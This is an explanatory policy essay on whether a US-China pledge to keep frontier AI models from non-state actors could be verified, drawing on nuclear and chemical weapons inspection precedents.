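# Can a promise not to proliferate frontier AI models be verified?

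## What the promise says and the separate claims inside it

On 14 May 2026, during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol on "best practices" for artificial intelligence. Its purpose, Bessent told CNBC (2026), was "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He was referring to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and had just been discussing Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, and the releases that would soon follow from OpenAI and Google. A non-state actor is any person, company or group outside government. This is therefore a non-proliferation promise, like the promises states have made about nuclear weapons, because it aims to keep a dangerous capability in few hands. Whether anyone could tell that a state was keeping the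 promise depends on exactly what the state has promised, and little information about that is public.

### The record from May to November 2026

China's public answer came five days later. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). Guo did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The news agency AFP, in The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), presented Guo as "confirming" what Bessent had said, but Guo confirmed only that there would be talks. Bessent's account is still the only one of what the talks were supposed to achieve.

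The White House's official fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI, though it covers matters as specific as 200 Boeing aircraft and the expired listings of beef plants. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats it as significant that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit while Washington issued no parallel statement. The stated aim therefore comes from an American official with no document behind it, and it is missing from the Chinese government's record of the dialogue.

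When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments published statements on AI in nearly the same words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") for exchanging views on risks and benefits, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), includes an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. Both statements add a channel for AI incidents, and neither mentions non-state actors. The closest Chinese phrase to a mention of them comes from Xi's remarks to Trump on 24 September. *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, says Xi proposed that the two countries jointly guard against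 the abuse and malicious use of AI. His proposal covers misuse by anyone, including governments, and leaves open who may have the models.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent singled out their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no pledge about non-state actors. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short item from a news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what they are. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology.

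As of early December 2026, neither government has published the text of a protocol, and quite possibly none exists. The promise consists of one sentence in a television interview. Anyone asking whether a state could be caught breaking it has to supply the missing terms.

### What there is to get hold of

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set by a long computation called training. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model or modify it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The file is easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner has no missing file to notice.

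Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. Users can then change and run this open-weight model (often called "open-source") without the developer's knowledge or control. Almost all of China's models are open-weight, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). The leading American companies mostly sell hosted access instead. Customers send questions to the company's servers and get answers back, while the weights stay on those servers. The company can log requests, refuse them or close a customer's account.

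Hosted access still leaks information about a model through its answers. In distillation, someone trains another model on those answers so that the new model picks up some of the original's abilities. The distiller never has access to the original's weights, but gets a separate, usually weaker model that it owns outright.

The last basic term is compute, which means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model or, more loosely, the chips that perform them. Compute matters here because making a frontier model from scratch takes buildings full of machinery, while the finished model is a file that can be carried in a pocket.

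### Verification, and what it is not

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the exchange to illustrate what it calls the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals could both gain from an agreement, but neither can know whether the other will keep its word.

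Verification means getting evidence about whether another party is keeping a particular promise, and the evidence has to hold up even if that party is lying. People often use the word for monitoring and enforcement too. Suppose a state promises that one of its data centres serves a powerful model only to licensed companies. Recording who logs in is monitoring. Verification happens when somebody the state doesn't control compares those records with the promise, has some reason to believe the records are complete, and could conclude that the state has broken its word. Enforcement is what the other side then does about a violation, such as protesting, imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. The other side has to take on trust whatever the evidence doesn't cover.

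By this standard, much existing AI oversight is not verification. Rules in the EU, the United States and China require developers to document and report on their own systems. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, says such self-reporting does not replace external checks. Cooperation between US companies and their government was looser still. Bessent said in May that all of it so far had been voluntary.

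### Why Bessent's sentence is hard to check

The term "non-state actors" includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and most other developers of frontier models. Read literally, the promise put the United States in breach as soon as Bessent stated it. Bessent presumably meant *unauthorised* non-state actors, meaning any person, company or group that the promise does not permit to hold or use the models it covers. That definition excludes licensed private developers.

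This repair requires a list of who is authorised, and much of what the promise means would depend on that list. The list would be long. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected outsiders access to Mythos for defensive security work, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The list would also keep changing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive cybersecurity and biology queries. Three days later the US government ordered limits on foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users. A foreign firm using Fable 5 would have gone from authorised to unauthorised and back in about five weeks without doing anything differently. If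 each state may add names to its own list at any time, it can also excuse any breach by authorising the offender afterwards.

The phrase "get ahold of" could mean either possessing the weights or merely using the model. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported the same interview for Reuters and described the aim as keeping "non-state bad actors from exploiting" the models, which is a different promise. If the promise is about possession, a criminal gang using a paid account doesn't breach it, because the gang never obtains the weights. On Lawder's reading, the gang's use is what the promise is meant to prevent, and a respectable laboratory that quietly holds a stolen copy might not breach it. A checker would need to monitor the sites that hold a frontier model's weights under the first reading and the model's customers under the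 second. The sites are probably few enough to list, while the customers may number in the millions.

Bessent's sentence also mixes two kinds of duty. "Make sure" is a duty of result, which the state fails if any model gets out, however careful it was. "Best practices" is a duty of effort, which the state meets by taking reasonable precautions, even if thieves get in anyway. (The UN Security Council leaned towards a duty of effort in 2004 with Resolution 1540, on non-state actors and weapons of mass destruction.) The choice matters a great deal for verification, because outsiders can observe a state's precautions but not the absence of a leak.

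Finally, "these models" is undefined. A protocol would have to set a threshold, by capability or by training compute, that separates the covered models from the rest. It would also have to specify which models each state is responsible for. If thieves take an American model and run it on rented machines in China, the US government has failed to guard it and the Chinese government is failing to remove it. Bessent's sentence does not specify which government would be responsible.

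### Five ways out and a clause for each

A covered model, or its abilities, can reach an unauthorised non-state actor by five routes. The developer can publish the weights. An intruder can steal them or an employee can leak them. Someone can distil the model by training another model on its answers. The actor can use the model on the owner's servers. A group with enough chips can also train an equally powerful model itself, without taking anything from an existing owner.

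A minimal draft treaty might have one clause for each route. "Declared sites" are the data centres and laboratories that a state has listed and opened to checking.

| Route | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Publication | No public site shall offer the weights of a covered model for download. |
| Theft or leak | No copy of a covered model's weights shall exist outside the declared sites. |
| Distillation | No unauthorised non-state actor shall train a model on the answers of a covered model. |
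| Hosted access | Every provider shall establish the identity of each customer of a covered model and shall serve only authorised customers. |
| Independent training | No unauthorised non-state actor shall train a model above the threshold. |

The routes are connected. Distillation usually begins with an ordinary customer account, so the distillation clause is harder to keep if a provider doesn't check carefully who its customers are. If a thief posts a stolen model online, a hidden breach of the theft clause becomes a visible breach of the publication clause, and the victim may well discover the theft that way.

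### What one counterexample can and cannot do

Four of the five clauses begin with "No". Each denies that something exists, so a single counterexample would refute it, but searching without finding one can never quite prove it. The four clauses differ in where a counterexample would be.

Anyone can look for a published model, including journalists and rival governments, and a model that nobody can find has hardly been published. So if many people search and find nothing, that is decent evidence that the promise not to publish has been kept. A stolen copy could be on any drive in any country, and whoever has it wants to keep it secret, so failing to find one is little evidence that none exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main difficulties of the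 field.

How much an observer learns from a check that raises no alarm depends on its detection probability, *p*, which is the chance that it raises an alarm if a breach has occurred. Suppose for simplicity that there are no false alarms, and that the observer puts the chance of a breach at *b* before the check. If the check raises no alarm, that chance falls to *b*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *bp*). With *b* at 20%, it falls to about 1% if the check would catch 95% of breaches, but only to about 19% if the check would catch 5%.

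At least the first half of the hosted-access clause is different, because it requires a provider to do something at a known place, where inspectors can check whether it does. They can read the sign-up procedure, try to open an account under a false name and compare a sample of customers with the list. An inspector with a checklist and a right of entry can likewise determine whether a site complies with a clause such as "each declared site shall apply the controls listed in the annex".

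Replacing every "No" clause with a list of controls would make the promise easier to check, but the state would be promising less. For theft, the draft above would become a duty to secure the weights in specified ways. Finding those controls in place on the day of a visit would not show that nobody had copied the file the year before, or that the controls would stop a competent intruder. A state could pass every inspection while its models were circulating among criminals.

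Distillation and independent training are harder to detect than publication but easier to detect than theft. Those responsible will try to hide what they are doing, but distillation requires a great many answers from a model on somebody's servers, and independent training requires a great many chips. Either can leave evidence.

### Checkable, limited, trusted

A clause can therefore get one of three verdicts. It is *checkable* if the checks would find a breach. It is *limited* if a state or a group could breach it undetected, but only below some stated size or speed. It is *trusted* if the only evidence is the state's word.

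The middle verdict is meaningful only if it comes with numbers. Suppose a provider keeps a complete record of its sessions with customers, and an inspector picks 300 at random and traces each one to a real, authorised customer. If 1% of all sessions went to people who should not have had access, the sample would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one session in a thousand did, the chance would be about 26%. So if all 300 sessions check out, the inspector can report that large-scale abuse is unlikely but small-scale abuse could be going on. That might be good enough for a model whose danger lies in heavy use, but not for one that can do the damage in a single conversation, as people fear with biological weapons.

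The verdict also depends on what access the inspected state allows. The 95% holds only if the record is complete, and the inspector needs some reason to believe it is. Without that reason, the verdict on the same clause changes from limited to trusted.

### Three approaches to checking

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and ten colleagues (2026), is the most recent attempt to work through these problems for the two countries. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. The paper examines how broad governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims", and divides the ways of checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It presents the three as complementary and the mechanisms as varying in maturity.

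Oversight in the ordinary sense relies on people: inspectors who visit, auditors who read records, and employees who can report a breach without losing their jobs. It is the oldest approach and can begin without any new invention. However, a person who can look around a frontier laboratory may learn things that its owner wants to keep from a rival.

Mathematical proof techniques let one party run an agreed program on its private data and convince another party that the result is correct without revealing the data, as Lawfare explains in the case of a US-China treaty. A provider could in principle prove that no name on a sanctions list appears among its customers without revealing the customer list. However, if the provider left some customers out of the data, the proof would still be valid but wouldn't show that the provider has no sanctioned customers.

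*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses taps on a data centre's network cables to record evidence of what the machines process. The operator commits to those records before anyone knows which ones will be examined. A random sample is then checked on computers with no outside connection, so that secrets don't leak. The design is meant to tell training apart from ordinary use and to confirm that only permitted models are running. A system like this would make it much harder to leave customers out of the data.

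All of this works only on declared sites or on data that somebody has handed over. Taps and logs would miss a copy of the weights kept at an undeclared site. This gap is most of the problem for the theft clause, but it hardly matters for the publication clause, which is checked by searching public sources anyway.

*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that a workable scheme could be built by combining special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with one data centre that both sides have verified and that can run privacy-preserving computations. By its account, the prospects are much worse for detailed rules on mobile AI-enabled devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, which would probably face severe political obstacles. Verifying non-proliferation is likewise more promising the more the activity being checked depends on large, fixed installations.

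### The argument over having the talks

US senators' views on talks with China do not follow party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, favoured a dialogue on parameters for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Such distrust is a reason to want verification, but the fear of theft is also a reason to keep inspectors out. Much of the technical effort goes into designs that let inspectors check without seeing much, because these try to meet both concerns.

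Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, voiced another kind of scepticism. In September he welcomed dialogue but insisted that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Giving inspectors the right to enter American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Beijing's reasons for wanting a protocol are less obvious. Bessent said China talks because the United States is ahead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives a fuller explanation in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese officials at first took Mythos for hype, or for a pretext to restrict Chinese access. Later they began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gives Beijing a real incentive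 to agree on rules about misuse, but a weaker one to agree that fewer people should have such models, since being shut out is part of what worries it.

People who favour talks disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested red lines, including model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals ask for too much. They want experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no bargaining. They also adopt the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side does what it already thinks wise. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over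 the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, so neither needed to verify anything.

That model suits some of the five clauses better than others. A country that protects its weights from thieves benefits whatever its rival does, so parallel action makes sense there even if verification fails. It suits publication less well, because anyone can download a model that a laboratory in either country puts online. American restraint achieves little if a Chinese developer releases an equally capable model a few months later, and the reverse is also true. Each side therefore has a reason to make its restraint on publication conditional on the other's, and then it needs to know what the other is doing.

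Outsiders could most easily check the clause on open-weight models, using a search engine and a download. Unfortunately, this clause also conflicts most directly with what both the Chinese and US governments have been encouraging, and it is where MacCarthy and Schonander most want negotiators to hold back. They argue that China has built its AI strategy on open-weight models and would see pressure to restrict them as a backdoor attempt to slow its industry. Washington is also poorly placed to apply that pressure, since its own AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

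## What nuclear and chemical inspectors can and cannot check

States have long promised to limit the spread of dangerous weapons, and two international bodies send inspectors to check some of those promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, covers nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, covers toxic chemicals. Both are good at confirming what a state has declared but much less reliable at finding what it has hidden. No inspectors check most of the promises closest to Bessent's, which are to keep weapons away from private groups.

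### Counting plutonium

Nuclear safeguards, meaning the IAEA's inspections and accounting, begin with a declaration. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a state without nuclear weapons must list its nuclear material and describe the plants that hold it. Plant operators divide their sites into accounting areas, measure everything that enters or leaves each area, and regularly take stock of what is inside. Then they work out a balance:

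material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store full of sealed containers, there should be no gap between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found. A plant that dissolves used fuel or presses plutonium powder almost always has a gap, because every measurement is slightly off. Inspectors take their own measurements and test whether measurement error alone could explain it.

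In a large plant, measurement error can account for a large amount of missing material. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, and the material balance has a standard error of 1%, or 8 kg. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives 1% as a typical false alarm probability, the chance that a test indicates missing material when nobody has taken any. If errors follow a normal distribution, the measured shortfall would have to reach about 19 kg to raise an alarm. If someone removed 8 kg, the test would raise an alarm only about 9% of the time.

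Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope, and for less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of the isotope. The IAEA plans its inspections around these figures, which allow for waste in manufacturing.

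The IAEA also plans its inspections around how long a state would need to make bomb components. It estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days if it started from plutonium metal, one to three months if the plutonium were still in used fuel, and three to 12 months if it started from low-enriched uranium. The glossary's 2001 edition gives the IAEA's goals for detecting a diversion: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may allow itself longer in states where it has found no sign of hidden activity. Even if inspectors met the one-month goal, a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the components before they noticed.

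Inspectors measure only a sample of containers. If a store has *N* containers and a thief would have to empty *D* of them to collect a significant quantity, the IAEA's formula for the number to check is *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), where β is the accepted chance of missing the theft. For example, if 100 containers hold 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four. Inspectors must check 44 containers to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, 16 for a 50% chance, and six for a 20% chance. The IAEA calls these three probabilities high, medium and low.

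A cleverer thief would take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Inspectors would then almost certainly pick a tampered container, but it would be only 5% short, and a crude instrument would not detect the difference. The probability of detection is the chance of picking a tampered container multiplied by the chance of recognising the tampering. Inspectors therefore split their sample between quick checks and precise ones.

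Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep a count valid until their next visit. One type of electronic seal monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable around a container and logs every opening. If the seal is intact and the cameras recorded nothing odd, inspectors don't have to measure again. If the seal is broken, they do, because somebody may have stolen material or knocked the seal off by accident.

The IAEA has not always completed all its planned checks. In 2000, it fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities holding the most weapons-relevant material, and its timeliness goal at 85%, according to a 2017 book from FDD, a Washington research institute.

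### How much a clean inspection tells

Suppose an outside government thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has diverted plutonium from a store. Inspectors visit and find nothing wrong. With no false alarms, the formula from the previous section gives the suspicion that remains:

| Detection probability | Suspicion before | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (high) | 20% | 2.4% |
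| 50% (medium) | 20% | 11% |
| 20% (low) | 20% | 17% |

One clean result at the low level barely reduces suspicion, but repeating the check helps. An emptied container stays empty, so each new random sample gives inspectors another chance to find it. Twelve independent checks at the low level have a combined detection probability of about 93%, and if all twelve were clean, the suspicion would fall to 1.7%.

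With a false alarm probability of 1%, an alarm from even the low-level check would raise the government's suspicion from 20% to 83%. But if the suspicion had started at 1%, even an alarm from the high-level check would raise it to only about 48%. Most inspected states are presumably innocent, so inspectors have to treat an alarm as a reason to look further.

Inspectors have no chance of detecting a breach that happened somewhere they never go. If they suspect such a breach with 20% probability, that probability stays at 20% after any number of clean visits to other places.

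### Looking for what nobody declared

Iraq showed that even perfect accounting at declared sites could miss a secret weapons programme. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes the extensive secret programme discovered there after the 1991 Gulf War, part of it close to research sites under safeguards. In 1992, IAEA investigators found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

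The IAEA responded with new techniques and, in 1997, a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its basic agreement. States that sign it declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit places beyond the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice. When already at a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

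Once inside a plant, inspectors can wipe surfaces with ultra-clean cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium scatters particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and the mix of isotopes in a single particle can reveal what somebody did in the room, possibly years earlier. The method is so sensitive that inspectors first swipe their own hands and clothes, in case they have brought particles from the last plant they visited.

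Inspectors still need some idea of where to take swipe samples. The protocol does not let them check every declaration mechanically, and sampling air, soil or water across a wide area needs separate approval from the IAEA's board. At best, the agency reaches what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This conclusion rests on finding no indication of anything hidden, which is weaker than establishing that nothing is hidden.

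*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, reports that an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then went in and found violations. Their right of entry and laboratory methods were extremely useful once outsiders had told them where to look.

The United States and China have never had to accept this full system, so an "IAEA for AI" would subject them to more inspection than either has accepted for uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and it chooses some to inspect. Its 2024 conclusions on those five states covered only material "in selected facilities", as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across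 190 states in 2024*. Their agreements also let them withdraw material from inspection.

### Inspecting a chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is in some ways the better precedent for those two countries. Both are full members, the treaty has no privileged class of states, and many of the plants that inspectors visit belong to private companies.

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Negotiators chose the entries by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The duty to report varies accordingly. Under an OPCW checklist for legislators, states declare sites that produce, process or consume Schedule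 2 chemicals, but only sites that produce Schedule 3 chemicals. Companies report to their government, which reports to the OPCW, and inspectors visit a selection of plants to check the reports against what they find. They also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

A list alone would be easy to evade, because a chemist can invent a poison that isn't on it. The convention therefore also has a "general purpose criterion", which counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies need it, but a chlorine bomb is still a chemical weapon. The criterion keeps the ban up to date but makes verification harder, since an inspector can check a tank against a list but has to infer a purpose from circumstances. An AI protocol will face the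 same trade-off if it bans the misuse of models as well as the spread of listed ones.

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection. The accused state has no right to refuse, and inspectors can set out at short notice. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, though the OPCW (2025) was still reporting to its members on its readiness to carry one out. After the chemical attack on Douma in Syria in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

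When Congress wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Lawmakers could plausibly write a similar clause for frontier AI laboratories.

Syria is the convention's hardest case. It joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which most observers thought it had eliminated under OPCW supervision by 2016. Investigators later established that Syria had kept using chemical weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The scale of what it may have hidden became clearer only after the government fell. In March 2026, the UN disarmament official Adedeji Ebo told the Security Council that more than a hundred undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By April, inspectors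 working with the new government had visited 20 places and collected 19 samples. The OPCW (2026) judged that at least two of those places might have belonged in Syria's declaration. The new authorities also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents, which the OPCW had been unable to get under the old government despite having inspectors, laboratories and good reason for suspicion for a decade.

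### Promises about private recipients

Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly check whether a state is making weapons for itself. Bessent's promise is about whether AI models reach somebody else. Four existing agreements contain a similar promise.

The oldest of these promises is Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers terrorists and companies as well as governments. But the treaty's inspection article, Article III, applies only to states without nuclear weapons, to stop them diverting peaceful nuclear material to weapons. So nobody inspects the United States or China to see whether it has handed a warhead to a private group. Article I also has a gap in its wording, because it forbids helping any "non-nuclear-weapon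 State" to make a bomb but doesn't mention helping a private group make one.

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans transferring chemical weapons to anyone or helping anyone do what the convention forbids. Of the four promises, this one is subject to the most inspection. Inspectors routinely visit declared plants, which makes it harder to divert chemicals, and a state that suspected a secret transfer could demand a challenge inspection.

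The convention relies on each country's police to enforce its ban among people inside that country. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, Article VII requires each member to make the banned activities crimes under its own law. Members must also set up a national authority and tell the OPCW what laws they have passed. The OPCW can read those laws, but they do not show whether the police would notice a nerve agent laboratory in a farmhouse.

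The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material deals directly with theft. At first it mainly covered material in international transport, but an amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to material stored and used within member countries. Members must guard their material, punish thieves and help one another recover what is stolen. They tell the IAEA which laws they have passed to do this, but the convention gives the agency no right to inspect the guards and fences.

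Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, comes closest to Bessent's sentence. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. States must ban non-state actors from acquiring the weapons, account for and secure related materials, and control their borders and exports. Each state reports to a committee on the steps it has taken or intends to take, but the resolution provides for no inspections. Merav Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how it changed during negotiation from a plan for actively countering proliferation into a code of conduct that the council's five permanent members could accept.

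| Promise | Private recipients | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | Covers transfers to anybody | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | Covers transfers to anybody | OPCW inspectors at declared plants, and elsewhere after a challenge |
| Physical protection convention | Covers thieves and smugglers | States inform the IAEA of their laws |
| Resolution 1540 | Its main subject | States report to a UN committee |

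Resolution 1540 offers a solution to one problem with Bessent's wording. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. That definition would cover a criminal gang but not a licensed Anthropic or OpenAI. However, a state could still authorise an offender after the fact.

The pattern in the table probably reflects the limits of what states can and will let inspectors check. A state can open a plutonium store to inspectors, but it can't open every garage in the country, and no government wants foreigners to supervise its police. Negotiators therefore settled for promises to make an effort and file paperwork. On the scale used here, these promises are largely *trusted*, except where a declared plant is the likely source of a leak.

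### How the failures came to light

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and copied its designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This was much like a theft of model weights, because the Dutch still had their drawings and no uranium was missing. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Libya had, but IAEA inspectors visiting it had not found the purchases. American and British intelligence services penetrated the network, and in October 2003 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was stopped and searched. Khan confessed on television the following February, less than three months before the vote on Resolution 1540. In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the network's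 sensitive information had existed in electronic form, which made it easier to pass on. Nobody knew how many copies of the files existed, even though investigators could count the centrifuges in Libya.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. It had used sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, the OPCW's routine inspections would probably not have helped, because they start from declared plants and the cult would not have declared its own. Japanese police had found chemical traces of sarin in soil near the cult's compound months before the subway attack, and they were preparing a raid when it happened. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995, so the convention's most useful provision against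 Aum would have been its requirement that members ban chemical weapons in national law.

Nuclear theft by insiders has also come to light by luck. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to fall within the losses that the plant's accountants tolerated. Police caught him because he was travelling with acquaintances whom they suspected of stealing batteries. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database now lists more than 4,000 cases of nuclear or radioactive material out of proper control since 1993, most of them unconnected with trafficking. States report cases voluntarily, so the database includes only those they have noticed and chosen to share, and a high count could reflect either lax security or good policing.

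These cases may understate what inspections achieve, because a government that drops a plan for fear of inspectors usually leaves no record of it. The IAEA itself calls the deterrent effect essentially impossible to quantify. Iraq's choice of a secret programme is some evidence that safeguards made using declared facilities unattractive. But building a bomb in secret requires secret plants, which are expensive and give spies and satellites something to find, while a stolen AI model may need only a hard drive and somewhere to run it.

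### Applying the methods to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec asked which parts of the IAEA model might be useful separately, whereas many critics have dismissed "an IAEA for AI" as a whole. Krawec judged each tool on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon it could start, and discussed three in detail.

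The IAEA's database of public information gets the highest rating. Software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without asking any government. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating because developers already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks but can stop at any time. Krawec's equivalent of a plant's inventory of nuclear material is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. It gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

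These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. The top-rated database would help with the clause on publication but would rarely reveal a stolen model that the thief kept secret. The low-rated hardware inventory would show more about who can train a large model, but not who has copied the weights. Krawec's more useful lesson for a protocol may be to combine sources. The IAEA compares what a state reports, what inspectors find and what outsiders publish, so a state that lies has to keep all three consistent.

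Some of the IAEA's methods would carry over almost unchanged. States could declare the data centres that hold covered models, and inspectors could check random samples of records using the same formula as for containers. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators send daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox before they know whether inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random day and compare the plant with the figures, which the operator can no longer adjust to suit the visit. The network-tap design for data centres described in the previous section also relies on this kind of advance commitment.

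Managed access would also carry over to frontier AI laboratories, which have similar reasons to limit what visitors see. A state may ask the IAEA to arrange a visit so that inspectors don't see commercial secrets or information that would help somebody build a weapon, provided they can still answer the question that prompted the visit. Centrifuge plants are the best example, because the layout of the machines is a valuable secret. The IAEA makes special short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls of plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. Inspectors look around, measure radiation and take swipe samples, under rules meant to protect the technology.

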